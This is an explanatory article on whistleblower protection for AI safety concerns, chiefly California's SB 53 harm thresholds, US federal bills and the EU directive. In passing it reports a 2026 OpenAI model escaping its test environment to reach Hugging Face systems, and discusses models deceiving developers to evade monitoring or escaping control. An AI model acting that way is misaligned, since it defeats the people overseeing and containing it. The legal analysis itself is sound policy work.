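# Which AI safety concerns whistleblower laws protect, and how harm thresholds affect scope and litigation

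## How whistleblower protection works and why AI raises the question of scope

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer to punish the worker for the report, whether by dismissal, demotion or something less obvious. The United States has many such laws, federal and state, but none covers every complaint. A report that a law protects is called a *protected disclosure*. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, its recipient and what the worker believed. The subjects a law covers are its *material scope*.

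Whistleblower laws and bills on artificial intelligence differ sharply in which reports they protect. Some protect only reports of law-breaking. Others also protect reports of dangers, usually with a *harm qualifier*, meaning words such as "substantial" or "catastrophic" that limit protection to harm of a certain size, likelihood, kind or definiteness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a very high threshold. Critics say it leaves serious warnings unprotected and predict that disputes over the threshold will make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Assessing either criticism requires some understanding of how a retaliation case works.

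### What each side must prove

A worker who claims retaliation must show that the report was a protected disclosure, that the employer took an adverse action, and that the report helped cause that action. If the worker succeeds, the employer can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The California Supreme Court settled the state's test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*. According to Justice Kruger's opinion (2022), Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paints in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually ended the practice but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson, and some months later it fired Lawson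 for failing to meet the goals of a performance plan.

The trial court accepted that Lawson had a preliminary case but then required him to show that the poor-performance explanation was a pretext, and he lost. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Since 2003, California law has required the worker to show only that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if legitimate reasons also played a part. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired the worker anyway.

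Federal law on corporate fraud works the same way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a worker suing under the act does not have to prove that the employer had a hostile motive, and observed that Congress meant the framework to favour the plaintiff. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends the same two steps for AI statutes. Some other federal laws put a heavier burden on the worker.

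All of this helps the worker only if the report counts as protected. Because the causation test is so generous to workers, an employer has good reason to argue that the report is not protected.

### The stages of a case

Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims begin at the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2015) describes the process. The worker has 180 days to file a complaint. OSHA may investigate only if the complaint, supplemented by an interview if necessary, makes a preliminary case of retaliation. After OSHA issues findings, either side has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case anew. The case can then go to the department's Administrative Review Board and on to a federal appeals court. If the department has not reached a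 final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may start again in a federal trial court, where either side can request a jury.

The employee's burden of proof rises as the case proceeds. According to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, a digest of rulings, circumstances that merely suggest a link between the report and the punishment are enough for the investigation, but the hearing requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence.

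Other statutes, such as California's, let the worker go directly to court. Deadlines range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years for federal employees, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Whichever route the worker takes, the two sides can dispute whether the report was protected at nearly every stage.

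| Stage | What happens | The fight over whether the report was protected |
|---|---|---|
| Agency complaint, where the law requires one | The agency decides whether to investigate and then whether it has reasonable cause to find retaliation | The employer can argue that the complaint describes no protected disclosure |
| Motion to dismiss | The employer asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone | Taking the worker's account as true, does the subject of the report fall within the law? |
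| Discovery | Each side obtains documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath | The judge does not yet decide the point, but both sides gather evidence on what the worker knew and how serious the danger looked |
| Summary judgment | The judge ends the case, or one claim in it, if no disputed fact needs a trial | Could a reasonable jury find that the worker's belief met the standard? |
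| Trial | A jury or judge hears the witnesses | The jury or judge settles the disputed facts about belief and danger |
| Appeal | Higher judges review the outcome | What do the words of the statute mean, and did the court below apply them correctly? |

According to OSHA, a complaint before the Labor Department's judges survives a motion to dismiss if it gives "fair notice" of the protected activity and the adverse action. Federal courts apply a stricter standard, requiring the complaint to allege facts that make the claim plausible.

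Whistleblower cases can take years even when nobody disputes the size of a danger. PPG fired Lawson in 2017, and in January 2022 the courts were still deciding which test applied to his claim. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS, won a jury verdict, but an appeals court overturned it. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in February 2024 and sent the case back to the lower court. Both appeals concerned how to prove causation, and neither statute contains a harm qualifier.

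### One mistaken report under three standards

Workers usually report on incomplete information, and some turn out to be wrong. Suppose a technician at a cold-storage plant sees the gauge on an ammonia tank showing pressure near the bursting point and tells the safety regulator that the tank may rupture. The gauge is faulty and the tank is sound, and the company fires her.

A law that requires only *good faith* protects a worker's disclosure as long as she sincerely believed what she said. Illinois has such a law, which uses the phrase "good faith belief". LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* presents the Illinois statute as a possible model.

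A law that requires *reasonable belief* adds a second test. She must have been sincere, and someone with her training and experience must have been able to believe the same thing in the same circumstances. A reasonable mistake is still protected, so she passes if she had no reason to doubt the gauge. If she had walked past a notice saying the gauge was out of order, she probably fails, even though she was sincere.

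If the law protects only reports of an *actual danger*, she loses in both versions of the story because the tank was never going to burst, even though she could not have known that when she had to decide whether to speak.

American whistleblower laws usually use a reasonable belief standard. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal government employees, protects disclosures based on what the employee "reasonably believes" (Congressional Research Service, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, 2024), and the California statute in Lawson's case requires "reasonable cause to believe". The standard also makes any harm qualifier easier to satisfy. If a law protects a worker who reasonably believes that a danger is substantial, the court has to judge the danger as it looked to someone in her position, regardless of what engineers find out later.

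### What a harm qualifier can limit

The same tank helps to separate four things that a qualifier may restrict.

A legislature can restrict protection by the *size* of the harm, for example by protecting a report of a rupture that would kill sixty people but not a report of a leak that would send two to hospital. It can also restrict protection by *likelihood*, which is separate from size because a rupture that would kill sixty might be almost certain or barely conceivable. A third restriction is *definiteness*, or how precisely the worker can identify the danger. "The relief valve on the third tank has seized" is more definite than "maintenance here is so bad that somebody will die", though the second claim may well be true. The last restriction is on *how the harm comes about*. A law that covers only fires and explosions excludes a cloud of toxic gas, however many people the gas would kill.

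Statutes combine these restrictions. The Whistleblower Protection Act uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger", in which "specific" concerns how definite the danger is and "substantial" can cover both its size and its likelihood. The phrase contains no number and no list of causes. SB 53, by contrast, protects warnings of a "foreseeable and material risk" (California Legislature, *California Labor Code § 1107*, 2025) that a single incident of a listed kind would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

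Public argument over that definition tends to focus on the figures. Ganz and Koch also object to its list of routes to harm, and recommend that AI laws protect warnings however the harm would come about. They have a point, because even if California cut the threshold from 50 casualties to five, a worker who warned of harm by an unlisted route would still have no protection under that definition.

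### Why AI makes scope matter

In an old industry, a dangerous practice often breaks some rule because legislators and regulators have had decades to write one. But much of what worries people inside AI companies breaks no rule, or none that anyone can identify with confidence.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around its safeguards), will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this is illegal, and they doubt that an employee fired for confidentially telling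 a government agency would have had any remedy under the law at the time. They wrote before California passed SB 53, but the dollar damage in their example is far below that law's $1 billion threshold.

Something similar has since happened. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body beforehand.

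Private-sector workers have no general federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal employees. For everyone else, Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, and particular subjects, such as workplace safety and securities fraud. Most private-sector workers fall under at least one of these laws, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, but the technology industry has no statute of its own. An AI researcher who reports a danger can use Sarbanes-Oxley if the danger also involves shareholder fraud, and otherwise must turn to state law.

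For most people who build frontier models, the most capable ones, the relevant state is California. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the provision Lawson relied on, covers reports of a violation of any law or regulation, made to the government or inside the company. LawAI regards it as the most important existing protection for these workers, but says its main gap is that it does not cover serious dangers that violate no law. Judge-made law sometimes helps, because courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy. But even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply that doctrine, so relying on it puts an employee's career at risk.

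Few people outside the field paid attention to this issue until May 2024, when Vox reported on the exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff. The agreements barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Vox said was probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Within days, OpenAI apologised and told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would. A spokesperson told CNBC (2024) that the company would release them from the non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

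On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that existing protections were too narrow: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". They asked the companies, not Congress, for four commitments: to stop using agreements to prevent criticism about risks; to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body; to support open criticism that respected trade secrets; and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. The letter set no minimum level of harm. It referred to "risk-related concerns", and the risks it listed ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction.

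The letter raised two separate problems, the exit agreements and the gap in the statutes. A legislature can address the exit agreements by declaring that no agreement may waive a worker's whistleblower rights. But such a clause covers only reports that the law already protects, so an employee whose warning falls outside the law's material scope is still bound by whatever they signed.

Legislators and their critics have taken four positions on which reports the law should protect. The narrowest would protect only reports of law-breaking and leave other warnings to the company's discretion. The position California adopted in SB 53 adds reports of catastrophic risk, so a worker may also warn of lawful conduct if the foreseeable harm is enormous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, without setting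 a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The broadest position would protect any safety report based on the worker's honest or reasonable belief, with no minimum level of harm.

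## The view that only reports of law-breaking should be protected

The narrowest of the four positions would protect a worker only if she reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal. It sets no minimum harm, so a report of a missed filing deadline would qualify, as would a report of falsified safety tests. It would not protect a worker who reported a danger that no law forbids, even if that danger could kill many people.

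### Why tie protection to the law

Because laws are public, an engineer deciding whether to report a concern can look up the rule or pay a lawyer to do it, and learn roughly whether she would be protected. Her employer can do the same before deciding whether to fire her. There is no comparable public text for dangers. Competent people in the same company can disagree about whether a model's skill at hacking seriously threatens the public, and a statute that protects reports of danger leaves a judge to decide, perhaps years later, whether the worker's view was reasonable. Legal duties can be vague too, so the difference is one of degree.

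Another argument for this view is that a report needs a recipient who can act on it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* provides evidence for this, though LawAI wants broader protection. SB 53 lets some employees warn California's Attorney General of a catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General has "no clear mandate to intervene in the absence of a legal violation". The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. By contrast, a breach of SB 53's own rules can cost a developer up to $1 million.

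Supporters of this view can also argue that the legislature should decide which risks are acceptable. An employee who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous to sell disagrees with the legislature as well as her employer, and the company may fairly ask why it must keep paying her while she takes its confidential information to the government. Federal trade-secret law makes the same distinction between lawful and unlawful conduct. Since 2016, it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but, as LawAI points out, only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. A worker who reports a lawful danger could therefore be protected from dismissal and still be sued over the trade secrets in her report.

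Congress has already limited protection to reports of law-breaking in some heavily regulated industries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, the food safety statute protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The limit does little harm in the food industry because that act already forbids the sale of contaminated food. AI has no comparable body of rules yet. Defenders of the limit can answer that it will get one, and that each new duty on developers will expand what workers may report without an amendment to the whistleblower statute.

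### California: how a transparency law creates new violations to report

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the provision in Wallen Lawson's case, protects employees in every industry but does not cover contractors. This is a serious gap for AI companies, which often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Until 2026, few of the laws that section 1102.5 could apply to had much to do with the safety of frontier models. SB 53 then imposed transparency duties on the companies that build them, and a breach of those duties counts as a violation of law under section 1102.5. Any employee is therefore protected when reporting a breach, but only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI lists the main duties, most of which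 include a harm threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | What an employee could report | Limit on harm inside the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The company has misdescribed its test results | The falsehood must be material and must concern catastrophic risk |
| Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company has kept an incident quiet | For most kinds of incident, someone must already have suffered injury or loss |
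| Large developers must publish procedures for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, and follow them | The company has ignored its own procedures | The procedures need only address catastrophic risk |
| Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model | The report is missing or incomplete | None |

The ban on false statements widens protection the most. Suppose a company's testers find that a new model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, and the company then announces that it found no such ability. SB 53 forbids the false announcement, but it forbids the model's release only if the company's own framework does. A communications employee who has seen the test results and the announcement may now take both to the Attorney General, and her report of the false statement would also reveal the danger. She has no responsibility for safety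 and could not claim protection for reporting the danger alone. LawAI notes that employees had never before had this kind of protection for correcting their employers' statements about safety frameworks, though they may make such corrections only to the authorities, not in public.

The last column of the table matters as much as the duties, because even under a violation-only law, a worker has to estimate how bad a danger is if the rule her employer broke has a harm qualifier. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example, which misdescribes its cyberattack tests, probably does not violate SB 53, because the damage at stake is too small. To be protected, a worker who reported the misdescription would need to find another law that the company broke. LawAI reached a similar conclusion about an earlier version of the bill. If a company lied about a model that could teach terrorists to build conventional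 explosives, an employee who reported the lie would probably have had no protection. Conventional explosives were not on that bill's list of routes to harm, and they are not on the enacted list either.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody is hurt, the company need not report it under that heading, and an employee who complains that it went unreported is not reporting a violation. LawAI identifies one exception. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

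SB 53 requires each company to follow a framework that the company writes itself, within the subjects the law prescribes. The less a company promises in its framework, the fewer possible violations its staff can report. Under a law that protects only reports of violations, workers at a company that promises as little as it can would therefore have less protection than workers at a company with a demanding framework, though they probably have more to warn about.

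### The federal discussion draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Section 113 would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report an "AI violation". The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes this as "a violation of federal AI law", but the bill's definition is somewhat wider. It covers a breach of any federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI, which would include, for example, wire fraud in the sale of a chatbot. A breach of SB 53 would not count, because SB 53 is state law.

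Most of the section comes from the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), whose House version Obernolte sponsors. The Senate bill defines an AI violation as either a breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI. The draft's definition includes only breaches of federal law. The draft also omits the Senate bill's separate protection for reporting security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

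A danger clause may still have survived through a cross-reference. Besides AI violations, section 113 protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of section 2302 of title 5. These paragraphs are the core of the Whistleblower Protection Act, and this part of the U.S. Code recognises disclosures about, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. On a broad reading, an engineer at a private AI company would be protected when reporting anything a federal employee may report, including dangers that break no law. On a narrow reading, the cross-reference would not protect the engineer, because the two paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs.

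The official summary supports the narrow reading, as does *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper that describes the section as covering violations and doesn't mention dangers. But the narrow reading leaves the cross-reference with almost no effect. The draft defines an employer as a person engaged in commerce, which hardly describes a federal agency, and courts are reluctant to treat words in a statute as having no effect. The broad reading is therefore arguable, but a worker would be unwise to rely on it while the draft lacks a sentence settling the question.

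The reach of section 113 also depends on the rest of the draft. Sections 111 and 112 would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, and workers could report violations of those duties. According to DLA Piper, both sections would expire after three years. Section 113 has no expiry date, so if Congress let the other two lapse, the whistleblower protection would remain in force but cover reports about far fewer legal duties.

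The sponsors say the draft would "elevate" leading state laws, including those against retaliation, to national standards (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would strengthen protection for contractors, whom California leaves out, but it is doubtful that it would do the same for reports of danger. SB 53 protects some of these reports, while the draft, read narrowly, protects none. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though it is unclear whether that would include SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

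In July the sponsors turned the transparency and audit provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and left out the whistleblower section. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes nine sections, none of them on retaliation. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on 23 July.

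Even without a whistleblower section, the FRONTIER Act would change which reports California protects, because section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal law. The Act would also bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names SB 53 among its targets. The federal ban on false statements is in some ways weaker than California's, since it covers only knowing falsehoods in the reports that accompany a model's release, though the falsehoods need not be material. The federal incident rule is stronger, since a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Replacing state duties with federal ones could therefore shrink protection in some areas and expand it in others, even if section 1102.5 stayed the same. A Californian might lose protection for reporting a misleading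 statement but gain it for reporting a concealed near miss.

### The European Union's wider idea of a breach

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, also bases protection on law-breaking but defines it more broadly. It requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to infringements of that act.

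Article 5 of the directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. Neither section 1102.5 nor the American draft's definition of a violation includes the second category. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. A developer might run every required test on a version of its model with the riskiest tools switched off, then release the full version. Its lawyers might argue that it had complied with the letter of the act, but an employee could still report the practice because it defeats the purpose of testing. She could do so before the release, because the directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

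She must have reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she may report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. For general-purpose models, the relevant authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive did not apply to the AI Act during the channel's first eight months, so people who used the channel to report only a breach of the AI Act could not rely on the directive.

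Article 15 sets separate conditions for going public. A worker may do so if she has already reported to the authorities, whether or not she reported to the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or achieve little. The danger affects only where she may take her report, which must still concern a breach. According to LawAI, California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

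The larger difference is that the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so failing to deal with a serious danger can itself be a breach. An employee who thinks her company has released a model without adequate safeguards against misuse may have a violation to report in Europe even though she would have none under section 1102.5. The act's definition of systemic risk also contains a harm qualifier. It requires a significant impact on the European market and effects that can spread at scale, but gives no figure for deaths or damage.

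### Dangers that no law forbids

The main objection to protecting only reports of law-breaking, made in the 2024 open letter, is that this leaves out lawful dangers, which in AI may include the worst ones. LawAI gives the example of a company that knowingly releases a model able to give extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who reasonably believes a model gravely threatens national security or public safety should not first have to find a statute that it violates.

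Defenders can reply that the gap is in AI regulation, and that legislators should fill it there. If releasing such a model is intolerable, legislators should forbid it. A prohibition binds the company whether or not any employee is brave enough to speak up, and reports of violations are then protected automatically. Protecting employees who report lawful conduct encourages them to risk their careers for reports on which officials cannot act. Europe has partly regulated the danger itself, and its whistleblower protection expanded as a result.

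This is a good argument for regulating dangerous releases, but a weaker one for leaving workers unprotected in the meantime. Legislators can forbid only what they know about, and the first people to learn what a new model can do are usually the company's staff. Under a violation-only law, an employer can legally fire an employee for the warning that would have shown legislators what to prohibit. The history of financial regulation gives little reason to expect the rules to arrive in time. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron collapsed and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 crisis.

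Officials can sometimes act even when no rule has been broken. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has committed a violation. Some of the information the Secretary would need to identify such a risk might come from employees. The bill provides a confidential channel for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who used it.

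## The view that only reports of catastrophic risk should be added

People who hold this view accept that a law protecting only reports of violations does not cover the worst dangers of AI. They would extend protection to reports of those dangers only. California left section 1102.5 unchanged and added protection for reports of one narrow category of lawful danger. Since January 2026, some employees of the largest AI developers may report a danger that breaks no law, as long as it results from a catastrophic risk. The exact limits of this protection depend on Labor Code section 1107.1, which contains the protection, and section 1107, which contains the definitions.

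### What the employee must have reason to believe

Section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw (2026), bars a "frontier developer" from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting such a danger, or using a contract to silence her. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that publicly met this definition, OpenAI and xAI, though others have probably met it since. The dangerous model can be smaller, as Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said at the final committee hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

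Section 1107, which FindLaw also reproduces, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or property loss. LawAI says the definition of a covered employee could include people who work on information security, since part of their job is to prevent theft of the weights, or it could be limited to the safety team, or even to those members of it who deal with catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "unprecedented". Until a court chooses between the readings, an engineer outside the safety team cannot be sure that the provision protects her.

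Section 1107 uses the list of critical safety incidents only to identify which employees have protection. Those employees may report a danger resulting from a risk of future harm. The San Francisco Public Press misunderstood this when it reported that the law protects reports of only four types of incident, three of which require that someone has already been injured or killed. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protects people who speak up before any harm occurs, he gave an answer that matches the text: "I think it would be before or after."

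The employee's information must disclose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same two adjectives, so courts may well borrow from federal rulings on them. Unlike the federal act, California's law also requires that the danger be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model, acting alone, could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone. The theft is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk, but it is doubtful that a purely financial loss endangers public health or safety. If it does not, employees can rely on the $1 billion threshold only when they warn of damage that also endangers people, such as the destruction of a power grid.

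A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the statute attaches no percentage to either word. The model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so a risk can qualify even if a terrorist would do the killing. The incident must kill or seriously injure "more than 50 people", or do over $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so a gas release that killed ten people and seriously injured 41 would meet the casualty threshold. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the final hearing.

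All of this harm must come from "a single incident". LawAI points out that one model might threaten hundreds of lives in different ways and at different times without any single incident reaching the threshold.

In that incident, the model must do one of three things. The first is to give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is to carry out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is to evade the control of its developer or user. LawAI observes that the second leaves out any cyberattack or murder that a human directs, however many people it would harm.

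Finally, the risk must not fall under an exclusion. A model's answer does not count if the information is already public "in a substantially similar form". A researcher who sees a model explain how to culture a pathogen must therefore consider whether a determined reader could find similar instructions elsewhere. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This matters because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The last exclusion adds little to the definition. It covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

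The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" this, not proof, and she must report it to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority", which the law does not define, may exclude members of Congress.

Once she meets these conditions, she has several legal advantages. The burden of proof is the same as in Wallen Lawson's case, and a court may award her attorney's fees if she wins. The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

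### A looser test for the internal channel

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. A covered employee may use it if she "believes in good faith" that the company's activities present the same kind of danger. The ban on retaliation, however, protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief.

The difference could leave an employee unprotected. Suppose a safety researcher carelessly misreads a test, sincerely believes that a new model can design a pathogen, and reports this through the channel. The law allows her to use the channel this way. But if her manager works out who she is and fires her, she has no claim for retaliation under section 1107.1, because her belief was not reasonable. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who wrote a report, and LawAI, which identified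 the mismatch, thinks they will often be able to, particularly if they open the channel to only a few employees.

The statute may also have a gap in who can receive a report. If the company sends reports made through its channel to in-house lawyers, it could argue that those lawyers are neither the researcher's superiors nor covered employees, and so are not permitted recipients. A court might reject that argument, since people who investigate such reports are arguably "addressing" the risk, but the statute should have ruled it out.

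The two tests are defensible because a company loses little by listening to a mistaken report, while a ban on retaliation restricts whom it may dismiss. But an employee who reads that good faith is enough to use the internal channel may assume it is also enough to protect her from retaliation. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig thinks a good-faith standard for reporting would make the protections simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. It would not remove the harm threshold, since even the internal channel, which already uses that standard, is only for reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of SB 53.

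### How the provision narrowed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Its whistleblower clause, which the National Law Review quotes in part, would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as "mass casualties" (with no minimum number of deaths), at least $500 million in damage, or other grave harms of comparable severity. The Public Press describes the clause as covering any risk of serious harm, which overstates its scope.

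The 27 March draft of Wiener's next bill, *California Senate Bill SB53* (California Legislature, 2025), replaced "mass casualties" with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It defined employees to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The bill changed repeatedly before Newsom signed it on 29 September. The table shows the main changes, and its middle column comes from the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

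| | March 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a protected report of danger | A "critical risk" | A "catastrophic risk" | A "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| The model's part in the harm | The harm "will result" | The model will "materially contribute" | The model will "materially contribute" |
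| Number of events | No limit | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Those a model carries out or assists | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| People with protection | Employees, officers, and some contractors and advisers | Employees and contractors, with a ban on gagging outside evaluators | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

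The law's best-known figure, its casualty threshold, changed in workers' favour. It fell from 100 people to 50 in a version that the California Legislature considered before the September amendments, and that version apparently still protected contractors. Most of the other changes reduced workers' protection. The March and July drafts did not require a specific and substantial danger or restrict protection to employees with safety responsibilities. The change to the cyberattack provision may matter more than either casualty figure, because people direct most AI-assisted cyberattacks.

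The decisive amendments came between 2 and 5 September and replaced dozens of lines, according to the Public Press. The Assembly committee's September analysis says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and lists the removal of contractors among the concessions. Outside evaluators also lost protection. A company can now use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a catastrophic risk, as Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

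Nobody has fully explained who asked for which amendments. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders".

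### The supporters' reasons

In a letter reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) argued, as the 2024 open letter had, that "dangerous behavior at AI companies might not today be illegal". They wanted to extend existing protections to "material risks of serious catastrophic harm". Their argument explains why a law should protect some reports of lawful danger, but not why the danger has to be catastrophic.

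The Assembly committee's September analysis comes closer to giving a reason. It draws on a panel of experts that Newsom convened after his veto, which advised legislators to concentrate on what AI adds to older risks such as those from search engines. The committee argues that each kind of behaviour on SB 53's list once required expert knowledge. That is a fair reason for having a list, but it does less to justify the casualty threshold, because a model that helps a novice poison 20 people also gives him an ability he previously lacked. The panel set no casualty threshold in its passage on whistleblowers. It suggested that policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of activities than violations of law, and it mentioned "good faith" reporting.

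Wiener acknowledged at the September hearing that the bill would leave out some terrible harms. He mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, which he called "catastrophic for that family", and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill", though a single suicide does not reach the threshold.

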